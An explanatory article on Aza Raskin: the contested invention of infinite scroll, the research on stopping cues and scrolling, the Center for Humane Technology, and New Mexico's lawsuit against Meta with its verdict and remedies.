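# Aza Raskin: infinite scroll, the Center for Humane Technology and AI

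## How infinite scroll was made, and whether Raskin invented it

Aza Raskin is an American interface designer and campaigner. Journalists usually introduce him as the inventor of infinite scroll, a page design that loads more content as the user nears the bottom. He now says he regrets it. He co-founded two nonprofits. The Earth Species Project (ESP) has worked since 2017 on using AI to study animal communication. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), which he founded with Tristan Harris and Randima Fernando in 2018, campaigns on social media and AI.

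Many of Aza Raskin's ideas about software began with his father. Jef Raskin worked on the Macintosh project at Apple and wrote *The Humane Interface* (2000), which starts from the observation that people can consciously attend to only one thing at a time. An interface that makes them think about how to use it therefore takes at least a little attention away from their task. In 2004, father and son worked together on Archy, an experimental system that followed these principles. After Jef died in 2005, Aza founded a small software firm, Humanized, to carry on the work. One of its published principles was "Your train of thought is sacred." In January 2008 he and his colleagues joined Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He ran user experience at Mozilla Labs, became creative lead for Firefox in 2010 and left at the end of that year. Humanized had a working version of infinite scroll almost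 two years before he joined Mozilla, although NPR (2026) reported that he invented it there.

### How the page works

Infinite scroll replaced pagination, in which a site splits its content into numbered pages that the user must click through. Sites had a sound technical reason to use pagination. Bill Scott, a designer at the travel-technology company Sabre, explained in Looks Good Works Well's *Death to Paging!* (2005) that his team's scrolling tables became unusable beyond about 1,000 records because the browser had to download so much page code. Pagination could also earn publishers more money. A reader of Pot's *A case against pagers* pointed out that an article cut into three pages carries three times as many advertisements.

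The technical reason weakened around 2005, when web developers took up Ajax, a way for a script inside a page to fetch data from the server in the background without reloading the page. ignore the code's *New Design Patterns for the Web* (2009) described the recipe as "pretty simple", and it is:

1. The server sends a first batch of items as an ordinary page.
2. Each time the user scrolls, a script checks how far the bottom of the window is from the bottom of the page.
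3. When that distance falls below a limit that the designer has set, the script requests the next batch.
4. The script appends the new items below the old ones. The page is now longer, and the checking starts again.

Suppose the window is 800 pixels tall, the page is 4,000 pixels long and the limit is 400. The request goes out once the reader has scrolled 2,800 pixels, which puts the bottom edge of the window at 3,600. If the new batch is as long as the first, the page grows to 8,000 pixels, and a reader who was nine tenths of the way down is now less than halfway. The scrollbar handle shrinks and jumps upwards.

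Some designers avoided the jump by finding out the number of items at the start, sizing the scrollbar for the whole list, and fetching only the part the user scrolled to. This design and the growing page both remove the "next" link, and people in 2006 used the same name for both, but only the growing page hides how much is left. The difference affects who deserves credit for each design.

### Humanized's case against the "next" link

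Humanized built its version of infinite scroll into the Humanized Reader, a news aggregator that gathered posts from other sites into one stream. The firm called the feature Humanized History and explained the idea in a post titled "No More More Pages?". The fullest discussion of that post at the time was Matt (2006), *No more “more” pages?*, on Signal v. Noise, the weblog of the software company 37signals.

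Humanized's argument applied Jef Raskin's principle to a list. Page numbers don't indicate what is on each page, so someone who finds a good item on page four will struggle to find it again. Worse, each click on "next" moves the reader "from the world of content to the world of navigation", where they stop thinking about the text and start thinking about how to get more of it. Humanized wrote that this break "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", and many readers take it. The firm advised designers to supply more content without making users ask for it.

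The complaint is about friction, meaning any small delay or extra step that makes continued use less automatic. Coding Horror's *The End of Pagination* later used the same word to object to numbered pages. But the sentence about leaving the site combines courtesy to a reader who wants to go on reading with the site's interest in keeping that reader. The industry measures the second concern as engagement, or how much and how often people use a product, and advertising-funded platforms try to raise it. Humanized treated the two concerns as the same in its post. Microsoft, whose Live.com search site had a similar feature, did much the same. Matt quoted its explanation that most people never clicked "next page", so the company removed the link and found that people looked at more results than before. One commenter asked whether looking at more results was really the objective.

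Readers found practical faults within hours. One commenter, Matt, complained that Humanized had made the scrollbar misleading, since the apparent bottom of the page was really its middle. Another, John Zeratsky, argued that people navigating a long list need landmarks and a consistent indication of position, and that an endless scrollbar ruins the indication of position. Others worried about bookmarks, searching within a page, and people who browse by keyboard or without JavaScript.

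Raskin joined the thread to answer the critics. He agreed that what he called the "lying scrollbar" was a problem and said that Humanized had added large dates between posts to help people find their place. He added that anyone using a keyboard or scroll wheel would hardly notice the scrollbar moving. He also said that user testing was better than pontification, which was a fair point, at least about navigation.

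Raskin did not respond to a different kind of objection, which a commenter called Bob had already posted. Bob thought the feature suited a newsreader better than a page of search results, because the pause at the bottom of a page "can be a good thing" that makes people think about what they are really looking for. The end of a page is an example of what is now usually called a stopping cue, a signal that prompts a person to decide whether to go on. A commenter signing as asdf went further and predicted that users would lose track of what they had wanted and drift about as "Internet zombies". Raskin later made this objection famous himself, but it had already appeared in July 2006, in the same comment thread as his defence of the design.

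Some people in the thread also defended the idea. One reader who had tried the Humanized Reader said that waiting for a new page had often been enough to make them lose interest in reading something online. This experience supports Humanized's argument, but it is also a fair example of a stopping cue leading someone to stop.

### Who got there first

Scott has the earliest dated claim on the web. On 28 June 2005 he and his Sabre colleagues Darren James and Richard Cowin released LiveGrid, a free component that connected a table on a web page to a large set of data and replaced the previous and next buttons with a scrollbar. In one demonstration, the table displayed ten of about 1,000 films at a time, held about 30 in the browser and fetched the rest as the user scrolled. Three days later Ruby on Rails' *Rico does scrolling table on top of Prototype* (2005) described the result as "endless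 scrolling". Scott did not claim much novelty and mentioned that in 1998 he had written a desktop table that did the same thing. LiveGrid was the fixed-length kind, though. Its scrollbar spanned the full set of records and a label showed the user's position, so the list had a visible end.

Hugh Williams, who worked on image search at Microsoft, wrote in 2012 that he, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago invented infinite scroll in 2005 after going through records of user sessions over a pizza lunch. *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)* gives the numbers that persuaded them. Users stayed on the first page of results for around 75% of queries in ordinary web search, but only 43% in image search. To cover 75% of image queries, the team had to count the first eight pages, which meant about 160 pictures and seven clicks at roughly twenty images a page. One user went past page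 twenty before choosing a picture of a chocolate cake. Williams called the invention "an obvious step forward" for anyone who had seen this data. The scroll stopped at 1,000 images.

Williams was recalling this seven years later, but he based his account on a presentation and a patent from his time at Microsoft, and the patent is public. *Object search ui and dragging object results* (Farago, Williams and colleagues, 2010) lists nine inventors, and Craswell is not one of them. Microsoft filed the application on 14 February 2006, and the patent office granted it four years later. The claims include an "infinite-scroll component", so the company was using the term before Humanized published its post.

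The component calculates how much scroll space the results need and sets the length of a single page to match, so that users keep "an accurate sense of position". None of the claims describes fetching another batch as the user nears the bottom. Microsoft had therefore patented something narrower than the component's name suggests, and closer to Scott's table than to a modern social media feed.

Microsoft's released product went further than the patent. The company launched the test version of Windows Live Search on 8 March 2006, according to *Microsoft Revs Up New Search Engine* (Charny, 2006). Its announcement, preserved in CreativePro's *Microsoft Unveils Windows Live Search Beta*, advertised image results with "infinite scrolling". Windley (2006) watched the demonstration and noted in *Christopher Payne on Windows Live (ETech 2006)* that the scroll bar fetched information as needed, for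 both web results and images. Within days, the software designer Jan Miksovsky (2006) found it much faster to navigate than Google's numbered pages, though the scroll bar felt sluggish. A commenter on Signal v. Noise complained that the scrollbar on Microsoft's site froze and then jumped to a new position, which sounds very like the growing page. This makes it hard to argue that Humanized had a different invention altogether.

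Humanized published its post on 25 April 2006, seven weeks after Microsoft's launch. The date comes from the post's web address, which a reader copied into a comment under Pot's article. The post also raises the question of who at the firm deserved credit. Matt attributed it to Atul Varma, Raskin's colleague, and presented the argument about pagination as Varma's. Raskin, commenting underneath, used "we" throughout when describing what had been made, but he used "I" in his NPR interview twenty years later.

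Raskin's comment from July 2006 is still the best evidence in his favour. He wrote that Humanized had already come up with Reader when people pointed the firm to Live.com. He thought Microsoft had implemented the idea badly because it rebuilt the scrollbar, while Humanized used the browser's own. The claim that Reader came first rests on his word alone, and the trade press had been covering Microsoft's launch for weeks before Humanized published anything. But he was writing within three months of the post, to readers who had already brought up Live.com, and he conceded that Microsoft's version used a similar concept. Someone hiding a borrowed idea would probably have been less forthcoming. Williams's account also makes a coincidence easy to believe. If the step was obvious to anyone who had watched users click through pages, it is unsurprising that several people took it at about the same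 time.

So Raskin was not the first to invent infinite scroll. Scott had published something closely related ten months earlier, and Microsoft had filed a patent and released a product. (Scott's work also casts doubt on Williams's statement that Microsoft's image search was the first, unless tables inside a page are excluded.) The evidence best fits independent invention, provided the credit goes to Humanized, with Varma named alongside Raskin. *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces from the Institute of Network Cultures, uses similar wording. It lists LiveGrid, then Microsoft, and then says that Raskin "also invents" infinite scroll in 2006.

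It is harder to show that Raskin made infinite scroll popular. Humanized's post drew 64 comments on Signal v. Noise, and people kept sharing the link afterwards. But when other designers explained where they had seen the technique, they tended to name bigger companies. *Smart Scrolling with Bindows* (2007) cited Live.com and Google Reader. PhobosLab's *"Load More" is not the Answer* (2010) described Microsoft's search engine as the first. The web developer Paul Irish also did much to spread the technique with a plugin that took the posts from a site's existing page two and added them to the end of page one, so site owners needed no new server code. None of these writers traced the feeds of Twitter or Facebook back to Humanized.

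Raskin testified on 26 February 2026 in New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and reporters described his role differently. Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*, stated as fact that he invented infinite scroll, while Salvatore (2026), in *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears*, wrote more cautiously that he "said he was an inventor" of it.

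Meta's lawyer challenged Raskin less politely. In *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode from the following month, Raskin recalled the lawyer asking whether he knew that somebody else had published a blog post about inventing infinite scroll a couple of months before he did, and suggesting that he was therefore not the real inventor. The chronology is slightly off, at least as Raskin retells it. Scott's post appeared ten months before Humanized's, while Microsoft's patent application and product preceded Humanized's post by a couple of months. Raskin did not dispute the lawyer's point, and replied that it was rather good news because "I get to absolve a little bit of my guilt."

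It was a good answer, and it did little to weaken his testimony. He was there as a fact witness, someone who testifies from personal experience and not as an expert, and his experience of building infinite scroll does not depend on having built it first. But he and his organisation have not changed how they describe him. The text introducing the episode still calls him "the inventor of infinite scroll", and he calls himself the inventor in the episode, just before telling the story about the lawyer.

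## What Raskin regrets, and what the evidence says about infinite scroll

The guilt that Raskin joked about after his testimony had been public for nearly eight years. The earliest dated report of it appears to be BGR's *Insiders say they designed social media to be ‘behavioral cocaine’* (2018), published on 4 July. It covered Silicon Valley insiders' interviews with the BBC programme *Panorama*. Describing other people's work, Raskin told the BBC that companies were "taking behavioral cocaine and just sprinkling it all over your interface", and that about a thousand engineers had worked on each screen to make it as addictive as possible. The apology in BGR's article comes mostly from its reporter, who summed up the programme's mood with a sitcom catchphrase, "I've made a huge mistake".

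Raskin's statements became more personal in 2019. *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design* reproduces his tweet of 11 June, in which he said infinite scroll had taught him that making something easier to use "does not mean best for the user or humanity". Wikipedia's entry *Infinite scrolling* quotes two more of his remarks from that year. In one, he says he "did not foresee the consequences". In the other, he says infinite scroll was among the first products designed to "deliberately keep" users "online for as long as possible". These are hard to reconcile, because a designer who deliberately keeps people online expects them to stay. The second remark also conflicts with what he has said since, so Wikipedia may have left out some of its context.

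By 2026 he had a settled account. He gave it to NPR in Ma, Woods and colleagues' *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation* (2026), published on 7 April, and it makes three claims:

- Removing the stopping cue at the end of a page keeps people scrolling for longer than they want to.
- He promoted the design to Twitter, Google and other companies as "just a more efficient interface", and was blind to what they would do with it.
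- His good intentions made no difference because "in technology, incentives eat intentions".

Raskin also cited his own habit as an example, telling NPR that he used to disappear to the bathroom in the middle of dinner to scroll. He knew how the design worked but still had to write software to break the habit.

### What he could have foreseen

In *I regret it*, an undated Masters of Scale interview, Raskin said he had failed as a designer every time he asked users "to make a choice they don't care about". On this view, the "next" link was such a choice. But Humanized's 2006 post counted fewer readers leaving as a benefit of removing the link, and readers who leave when they get the chance do seem to care about the choice.

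So Raskin was not blind to the mechanism. Bob's comment about the usefulness of a pause was already in the Signal v. Noise thread when Raskin joined it. Twitter opened to the public only that July, so he probably pitched the design there after that discussion. (The account of these visits is his own, and he gives no dates for them.)

At a small software firm in 2006, Raskin could more reasonably have missed how much the setting would change. Someone catching up on posts in the Humanized Reader lost little by getting more of them. In a social media feed, the company chooses the posts, sells advertisements between them and never runs out. The fairest version of Raskin's regret is therefore narrower than his own. He expected people to stay longer, but assumed they would do so because they wanted to.

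### Hundreds of thousands of lifetimes

Raskin has also estimated the harm in numbers. The most widely repeated figure is 200,000 human lifetimes a day. Freedom, which sells software for blocking distracting websites, and Morris (2026), in *the man who ruined the internet*, both attribute this estimate to him.

The figure of 200,000 lifetimes a day cannot be right. An 80-year life lasts about 701,000 hours, so 200,000 lifetimes come to roughly 140 billion hours. The 8.2 billion people alive today live through a combined 197 billion hours or so each day, including sleep, so they would have to spend about 70% of their time scrolling. If only social media users are counted, assuming there are 5.5 billion of them, each would have to waste more than 24 hours a day.

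Other versions of the estimate are in circulation. Raskin told Masters of Scale that it was "something like half a million human lifetimes" a month, and added that he did not remember the exact number. Offline Manifesto's *Infinite Scroll* has 200,000 "collective hours" a day. The same assumptions give very different results:

| Version of the estimate | Total per day | Per user per day |
|---|---|---|
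| 200,000 lifetimes a day | 140 billion hours | 25.5 hours |
| 500,000 lifetimes a month | 11.5 billion hours | 2.1 hours |
| 200,000 hours a day | 200,000 hours | 0.13 seconds |

Somebody probably got a unit wrong. If the original figure was 200,000 lifetimes a month, for example, it would work out to about 50 minutes per user per day, which is at least possible. It would be unfair to hold Raskin to the daily figure based on other people's retellings.

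The monthly figure is in Raskin's own words, but it has a different problem. Two hours a day is close to common estimates of the total time users spend on social media, so half a million lifetimes a month is a reasonable guess at total use. But Raskin said that people waste this time, so his figure includes time they were glad to spend, such as looking at a friend's photographs.

The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) offer a better starting point in *Digital addiction*. They concluded from an experiment that digital addiction causes about one third of social media use. A third of Raskin's total would be roughly 170,000 lifetimes a month, or 40 minutes per user per day. That would still be enough to regret, though the estimate is crude because it applies one experiment to the whole world and includes all unwanted use, whether or not infinite scroll caused it.

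The same finding helps answer an objection Dinsmore (2018) raised in *The myth of social-media addiction*, a week after the *Panorama* reports. Dinsmore thought it hardly surprising that a company would try to keep its users online, and asked whether this made its products addictive. If Allcott and colleagues are right, Raskin's claim that people scroll for longer than they want is true of a substantial part of their use, but not most of it.

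### Putting the stopping cue back

To test whether infinite scroll is responsible, researchers could give half of a large group their usual feed and the other half the same feed divided into pages, then record for several weeks when each person stopped. A social media company could do this without much trouble, but it is much harder for outside researchers because they cannot easily alter the phone apps.

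*Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) came closest to isolating infinite scroll. The researchers wrote a browser extension for TikTok's website that could interrupt the feed with a "load more" button after a fixed number of videos, and could replace autoplay with a play button. Twenty people in their twenties tried all four combinations with their own accounts, and after each one they answered a questionnaire about how much control they felt. The average score was 4.56 with the normal feed and 4.75 with "load more", a difference that could easily be chance (p = .222). The play button alone raised the score to 5.25 (p < .001). Participants also overestimated how long they had been scrolling by about four and a half minutes, with or without "load more".

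These results are disappointing for Raskin but inconclusive. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the researchers ended every session after 4 to 12 minutes, so they could not tell whether "load more" made anyone stop sooner. Participants preferred "load more" to the play button. One said pagination was not very annoying and slightly increased awareness of the time spent.

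A study of Netflix users provides better evidence about session length. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 American users to leave autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days, then analysed Netflix's records of their viewing. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day on average and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. People also took about 24 seconds longer between programmes. Autoplay goes further than infinite scroll, which still requires people to keep moving a thumb. But both remove the moment when people would otherwise decide whether to continue, and in this study removing it clearly made sessions longer.

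Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tried the reverse, adding a cue to feeds that had none. For a week, whenever participants had been scrolling through short videos for 15 minutes, an app on their Android phones showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the phone vibrate increasingly strongly, or gradually obscured the video. Among the 104 people who experienced all three, the median time to stop was 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 with the vibration and 56 with the obscured video.

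Seven seconds is very short after a quarter of an hour of scrolling, which suggests that many people were ready to stop and only needed a prompt, as Raskin's account predicts. However, the researchers had no comparison group that scrolled without interruption, so they cannot say how many people would have stopped anyway. The pop-up had a particular advantage over vibration for people with low self-control. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that these users need an explicit signal, which an endless feed does not provide.

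Adding friction has drawbacks, too. Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, showed 30 students a feed of 30 posts. Half of the students could scroll freely, while the others had to react to each post, or mark it as not interesting, before they could see the next. The researchers then tested how well the students could tell posts they had seen from new ones, using d′, a score that rises when people recognise more of the old posts and mistake fewer new posts for old. The students who had to react averaged 2.89, against 1.20 for the free scrollers. They had also spent 8.67 minutes on the posts instead of 3.33, so they may have remembered more because they looked for longer. 53% of them found the design frustrating, and only 20% wanted to see it in more apps.

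Much unwanted use may begin before people start scrolling. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* logged the phone use of 269 teenagers for six weeks and, after the first two, added a hurdle whenever they opened a social media app. A short wait reduced daily use by 38.0% from the teenagers' own baseline. Asking them to plan their session reduced it by 33.8%, and asking them to reflect made no significant difference. The teenagers opened the apps less often, but stayed longer when they did. Infinite scroll can affect people only after they open an app, so it is unlikely to explain the habit of opening apps that this experiment disrupted.

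### The wine glass and the soup bowl

Raskin explained infinite scroll to NPR by comparing it to a wine glass that refills itself when you are not looking. He said you would drink much more because your brain does not "wake up" when you reach the bottom. The comparison closely resembles a famous experiment, *Bottomless Bowls* (Wansink, Painter and North, 2005), in which 54 people ate soup from either normal bowls or bowls that secretly refilled through a tube. The people with refilling bowls ate 73% more but did not believe they had.

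The soup bowl study is weaker support than it would otherwise be, because Wansink's scientific misconduct cast doubt on it (McInroy, 2024, *The Soup Study Revisited*). A 2019 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen*, questioned whether the experiment took place. The plan was to seat two people with refilling bowls and two with normal bowls at each table, which should have produced equal groups, but the study reported groups of 31 and 23. The apparatus also looked very difficult to hide. However, Wansink had two co-authors, and they had described the equipment in detail. The post left the question open.

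Another team has since repeated the experiment. FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2024 study by Lopez and colleagues, who registered their plan in advance. People with refilling bowls ate 32% more soup, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The effect therefore seems to be real, but less than half as large as Wansink reported.

It is harder to say how well the soup result applies to a feed. The effect may be weaker for scrolling, because the people eating soup did not know their bowls were refilling, whereas everyone who opens Instagram knows there will be more posts. But it may be stronger, because soup eventually fills you up and posts do not. The replication makes it more plausible that people rely on visible endpoints without noticing, but it can't be used to estimate how much longer anyone scrolls.

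### The scroll or the feed

Many people think Raskin blames the wrong part of the product. In *Time to reconsider infinite scroll?*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one person argued that the harm comes from ranking algorithms, unpredictable rewards and optimisation for engagement. Discourse has infinite scroll but shows a plain chronological list with no sponsored content, so the scroll "just replaces a 'next page' button".

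There is experimental evidence that content affects how much time people spend on social media. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, without changing how their feeds scrolled. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

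The Netflix experiment is the best reply to this objection. Everyone in it had access to the same service, and turning off autoplay still made sessions shorter. Good content and features like autoplay and infinite scroll probably reinforce each other. Ranking makes the next post worth seeing, and infinite scroll puts it on the screen before the user has decided whether to look. Few people would keep scrolling through dull posts for long. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* describes Purpose Mode, a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Distraction fell by 21%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, but because the extension removes all three features at once, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing infinite scroll.

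The objection weakens Raskin's case against infinite scroll itself, but it supports his claim that incentives eat intentions. Discourse and Instagram both use infinite scroll, and much of the difference between them is in what their owners gain from another minute of use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced advertising impressions, so a company funded by advertising has a financial reason to leave them in. Raskin's claim is less accurate about 2006, because keeping readers on the site was part of Humanized's intention from the start.

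### What a repentant insider knows

"Incentives eat intentions" also moves most of the blame from the designer to the system. Maria Farrell, a writer on technology policy, criticised this kind of story in her 2020 essay "The Prodigal Techbro". She argued that technologists who renounce their old industry get a warm welcome and invitations to speak and write, with their part in the harm treated as a qualification for explaining it. The people who had warned about the harm all along get far less attention.

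The criticism fits Raskin fairly well. Calling him the inventor of infinite scroll makes him sound both guiltier and more worth listening to, while the man who explained the value of a stopping cue in 2006 is known only as Bob.

The best reply is that insiders can reveal things nobody else can. A former Meta employee told Scientific American that the company had about 30,000 engineers during his second stint there, while fewer than 20 people on its well-being team focused on issues such as teenage suicide and mental health. An outsider would have struggled to find that out. Raskin has less of this kind of knowledge. BGR introduced him as a former employee of Mozilla and Jawbone, neither of which ran a social network. He can say from experience how Humanized built infinite scroll and how he promoted it. But when he says that thousands of engineers have run hundreds of millions of tests on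 their users, he needs the companies' own records to back him up, much like any other well-informed critic.

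## Raskin's work at the Center for Humane Technology and the case against Meta

Some of those records came out in New Mexico's case against Meta, where Raskin was a witness. By then he had spent eight years making the argument at CHT, usually in a less prominent role than Tristan Harris. Harris had worked at Google, where in 2013 he circulated a slide presentation about how its products compete for attention, and he has usually been the one to speak to Congress for CHT. Raskin helped write CHT's first funding deck in 2018, co-hosts its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, and appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Harris is the main figure. In CHT's episode about the Meta verdicts, Harris shared credit with Raskin, saying the two of them had laid out the industry's incentives in 2013, though accounts of that year's presentation usually name only Harris.

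### Freedom of reach

Raskin often gets the credit for the slogan "freedom of speech is not freedom of reach", which means that the right to publish something does not include a right to have a platform's algorithm show it to millions of people. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher and one of CHT's early members, made the idea well known in an August 2018 *Wired* essay, "Free Speech Is Not the Same as Free Reach". Raskin probably coined the phrase, but DiResta is the essay's only named author.

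The comedian Sacha Baron Cohen used the slogan in a 2019 speech attacking Facebook. In November 2022 Elon Musk announced it as Twitter's new policy, under which the company would leave hateful tweets up but show them to fewer people. DiResta had wanted platforms to fix algorithms that promoted harmful material. Musk's policy kept the algorithm and gave him another way to penalise particular posts. The slogan fits both aims because it doesn't specify who should decide how many people see a post.

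It does separate what users say from what a company does with it, and New Mexico built its lawsuit on much the same distinction.

### Suing over design

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an internet company as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. If New Mexico had sued Meta for failing to remove harmful videos, it would probably have lost. Attorney General Raúl Torrez therefore concentrated on Meta's own conduct when he sued in December 2023. The New Mexico Legislature's summary, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, describes the targets as Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, "not user content". New Mexico claimed that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms, and that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category more often used for things like smoke and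 polluted water.

Meta argued that Section 230 protected it. Its expert witnesses said that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. It also pointed out that teenagers in New Mexico face many other difficulties, and that other companies' apps contribute to any harm. After the verdicts, Meta and Google made a similar case to NPR, adding that there is no clinical diagnosis of social media addiction.

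Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court rejected the Section 230 defence in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He relied partly on an earlier Snapchat case, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a filter that displayed the user's speed. That claim was about a feature Snapchat had built and the dangerous behaviour it encouraged, so it didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

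The judge preferred the state's experts on causation. One of them estimated that a tenth of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. The estimate came from a 2023 survey and was adjusted for the other risk factors the survey recorded. Such a survey cannot easily rule out the possibility that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more, and the estimate covers every platform, not just Meta's. The judge weighed it alongside clinicians' testimony and other research, and concluded that Meta was a substantial cause of the problem but not the only one.

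### What Raskin could tell the jury

Raskin testified in February as a fact witness, so he could not give opinions about the industry. He told the Center for Humane Technology podcast that Meta's lawyer objected whenever he turned to the effects of incentives. The lawyers then went to the judge's bench, and a white noise machine kept him and the jury from hearing them. He said this happened every three or four minutes. Swift noticed that Raskin generally avoided the word "addiction".

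CHT's 2018 funding deck let Raskin get around the restriction. The state obtained Meta's copy during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Meta tried and failed to keep the deck out of evidence. He then read it aloud to the jury, including statements about harm to teenagers and democracy that he could not have made as his own testimony.

The funding deck is weak evidence of harm because it was written to persuade donors. It is better evidence that critics had made these arguments by 2018 and that Meta had them on file.

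Meta's own research was more damaging. Several witnesses discussed an internal report showing that the company knew by 2018 that features including autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". In his findings on infinite scroll, the judge cited this report, expert witnesses and two advisories from the US Surgeon General. Raskin's name does not appear in the 68-page judgment.

The jury reached its verdict on 24 March. It had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. It settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each:

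75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

Raskin said the jury had found Meta "maximally guilty", but this was a civil case and the penalty was for misleading people. The jury did not have to decide whether infinite scroll itself was harmful. Raskin was right that the $375 million penalty would not trouble Meta much. The company's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to PBS, so the penalty equals about 16 hours of revenue. Raskin put his hopes in the second phase of the trial, when the judge could order changes to the products.

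### A dial for the courts

Raskin's simplest remedy is to replace infinite scroll with pagination and stop videos from playing automatically. He told NPR that this alone "would already do a lot".

His more original proposal is a latency sanction. Latency is the delay before a page loads, and Raskin wants courts to be able to increase it:

1. A court finds that a platform is causing harm and orders it to add 100 to 200 milliseconds to each page load.
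2. The slower pages make some people leave earlier, or not bother opening the app, so the company loses engagement and revenue.
3. The court checks the harms again later. It shortens the delay if they have fallen and lengthens it if they have not.

A delay is attractive because it would reduce what a company is trying to maximise, whereas the company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The delay would also last as long as the harm did.

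To show that such short delays matter, Raskin said Amazon had found that it lost 1% of revenue for every 100 milliseconds of delay. The figure comes from slides that Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer, prepared for a talk at Stanford in 2006. Linden had described the tests on his blog that month: Amazon delayed pages in steps of 100 milliseconds for some customers and compared their spending with everyone else's. But he had left Amazon in 2002, so the tests date from that year or earlier, and he published no sample sizes or margins of error. The tests also measured shopping, which differs somewhat from using Instagram because a customer who gives up on a slow shop can buy the same book elsewhere.

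In a better-documented experiment, Google found a much smaller effect. Jake Brutlag of Google reported in 2009 that delaying search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced the number of searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%. If a teenager spends two hours a day on Instagram and the court adds a delay of 200 milliseconds, the teenager would save about two and a half minutes a day at Amazon's rate, applied to time spent, or about 20 seconds at Google's rate for a similar delay, roughly 0.3%. Neither rate was measured on a social media feed, but they suggest that Raskin's delay would have to be considerably longer to make much difference to one person.

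Infinite scroll could also hide the delay. It fetches posts before the reader reaches them, so a batch that arrives a fifth of a second late will often still arrive in time. Meta could offset any remaining delay by requesting each batch a little earlier. For readers to notice the delay, a court would need to order Meta to show posts on the screen later, which is more intrusive than an order to slow down page loads.

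Raskin's explanation of why the delay would work is also inconsistent. He calls it "subperceptual", meaning too short to notice, but compares it to the bad Wi-Fi on an aeroplane, which people certainly notice. Slow Wi-Fi acts as a stopping cue because you see that Instagram is slow and decide to do something else. A delay that nobody notices can't prompt that decision. If it reduces use, it does so by influencing people without their knowledge, which is close to what Raskin accuses the platforms of doing. He told Harris that friction "gives you your agency back", but it is hard to see how an imperceptible delay could do that, though a "next" button might.

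NPR put a more familiar objection to him, that this sounded like a "nanny state telling private companies to make their products worse". Raskin replied that people had said similar things about seat belts, and that "we make rules that keep us all safe". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the state should never regulate product design. It is less convincing as a defence of the latency sanction, because a seat belt protects the driver without slowing the car. Raskin was more candid about the slowdown in his other comparison, to speed bumps. The nanny-state objection is also weaker for children, whom the New Mexico case was about.

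Seat belts pose another difficulty for Raskin because a federal standard required them in every manufacturer's new cars from 1968, whereas a court order against one carmaker would have let its competitors carry on as before. He preferred the courts because he thought legislation was slow and would probably produce nothing, but the New Mexico case had only one defendant.

### What the judge ordered

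The second phase ran from 4 to 22 May without a jury. Shortly before it began, Meta threatened to withdraw from New Mexico, and the attorney general said this showed "how little it cares about child safety" (Gioino 2026, *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*).

Judge Biedscheid ruled on 6 August, and his findings about infinite scroll strongly supported Raskin's position. He found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and push notifications make the product highly rewarding, particularly for adolescents, and that many people find it "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling and very difficult to stop". He had also read the Surgeon General's 2026 advice that technology companies should eliminate infinite scroll and autoplay.

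He declined to restrict either feature because the whole industry uses both, and an order against Meta alone might damage its business while its competitors kept them. He also reasoned that restricting them might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, since they directly affect how users see other people's posts. He refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithms on similar grounds, and found the state's requests about them too vague.

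On the podcast, Raskin had welcomed the case as a precedent for ways to "route around" Section 230. Suing over design got New Mexico past that law when the judge decided whether Meta was liable, but not when he decided what to do about infinite scroll.

The judge had more freedom with features further removed from the posts themselves. Some of his orders match what Raskin and Harris had hoped for, and others are quite different:

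| Change | Raskin and Harris's hopes after the verdict | The judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Pages with a button to continue | No restriction |
| Autoplay | Off unless the user turns it on | No restriction |
| Page loading | An adjustable delay | Not considered in the judgment |
| Messages to minors | None from strangers | None from adults they are not connected to |
| Notifications to minors | No specific proposal | Mostly off from 10 pm to 7 am, and during school hours |
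| Like counts for minors | No specific proposal | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total use by minors | No specific proposal | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |

The cap of 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, will affect only heavy users. According to Meta's own data, the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, so it will certainly affect some. A teenager who reaches the cap loses both services until the next month, whereas a page break would only have given them a chance to stop. The judge could order the cap, though it is harsher, because it does not alter how posts appear.

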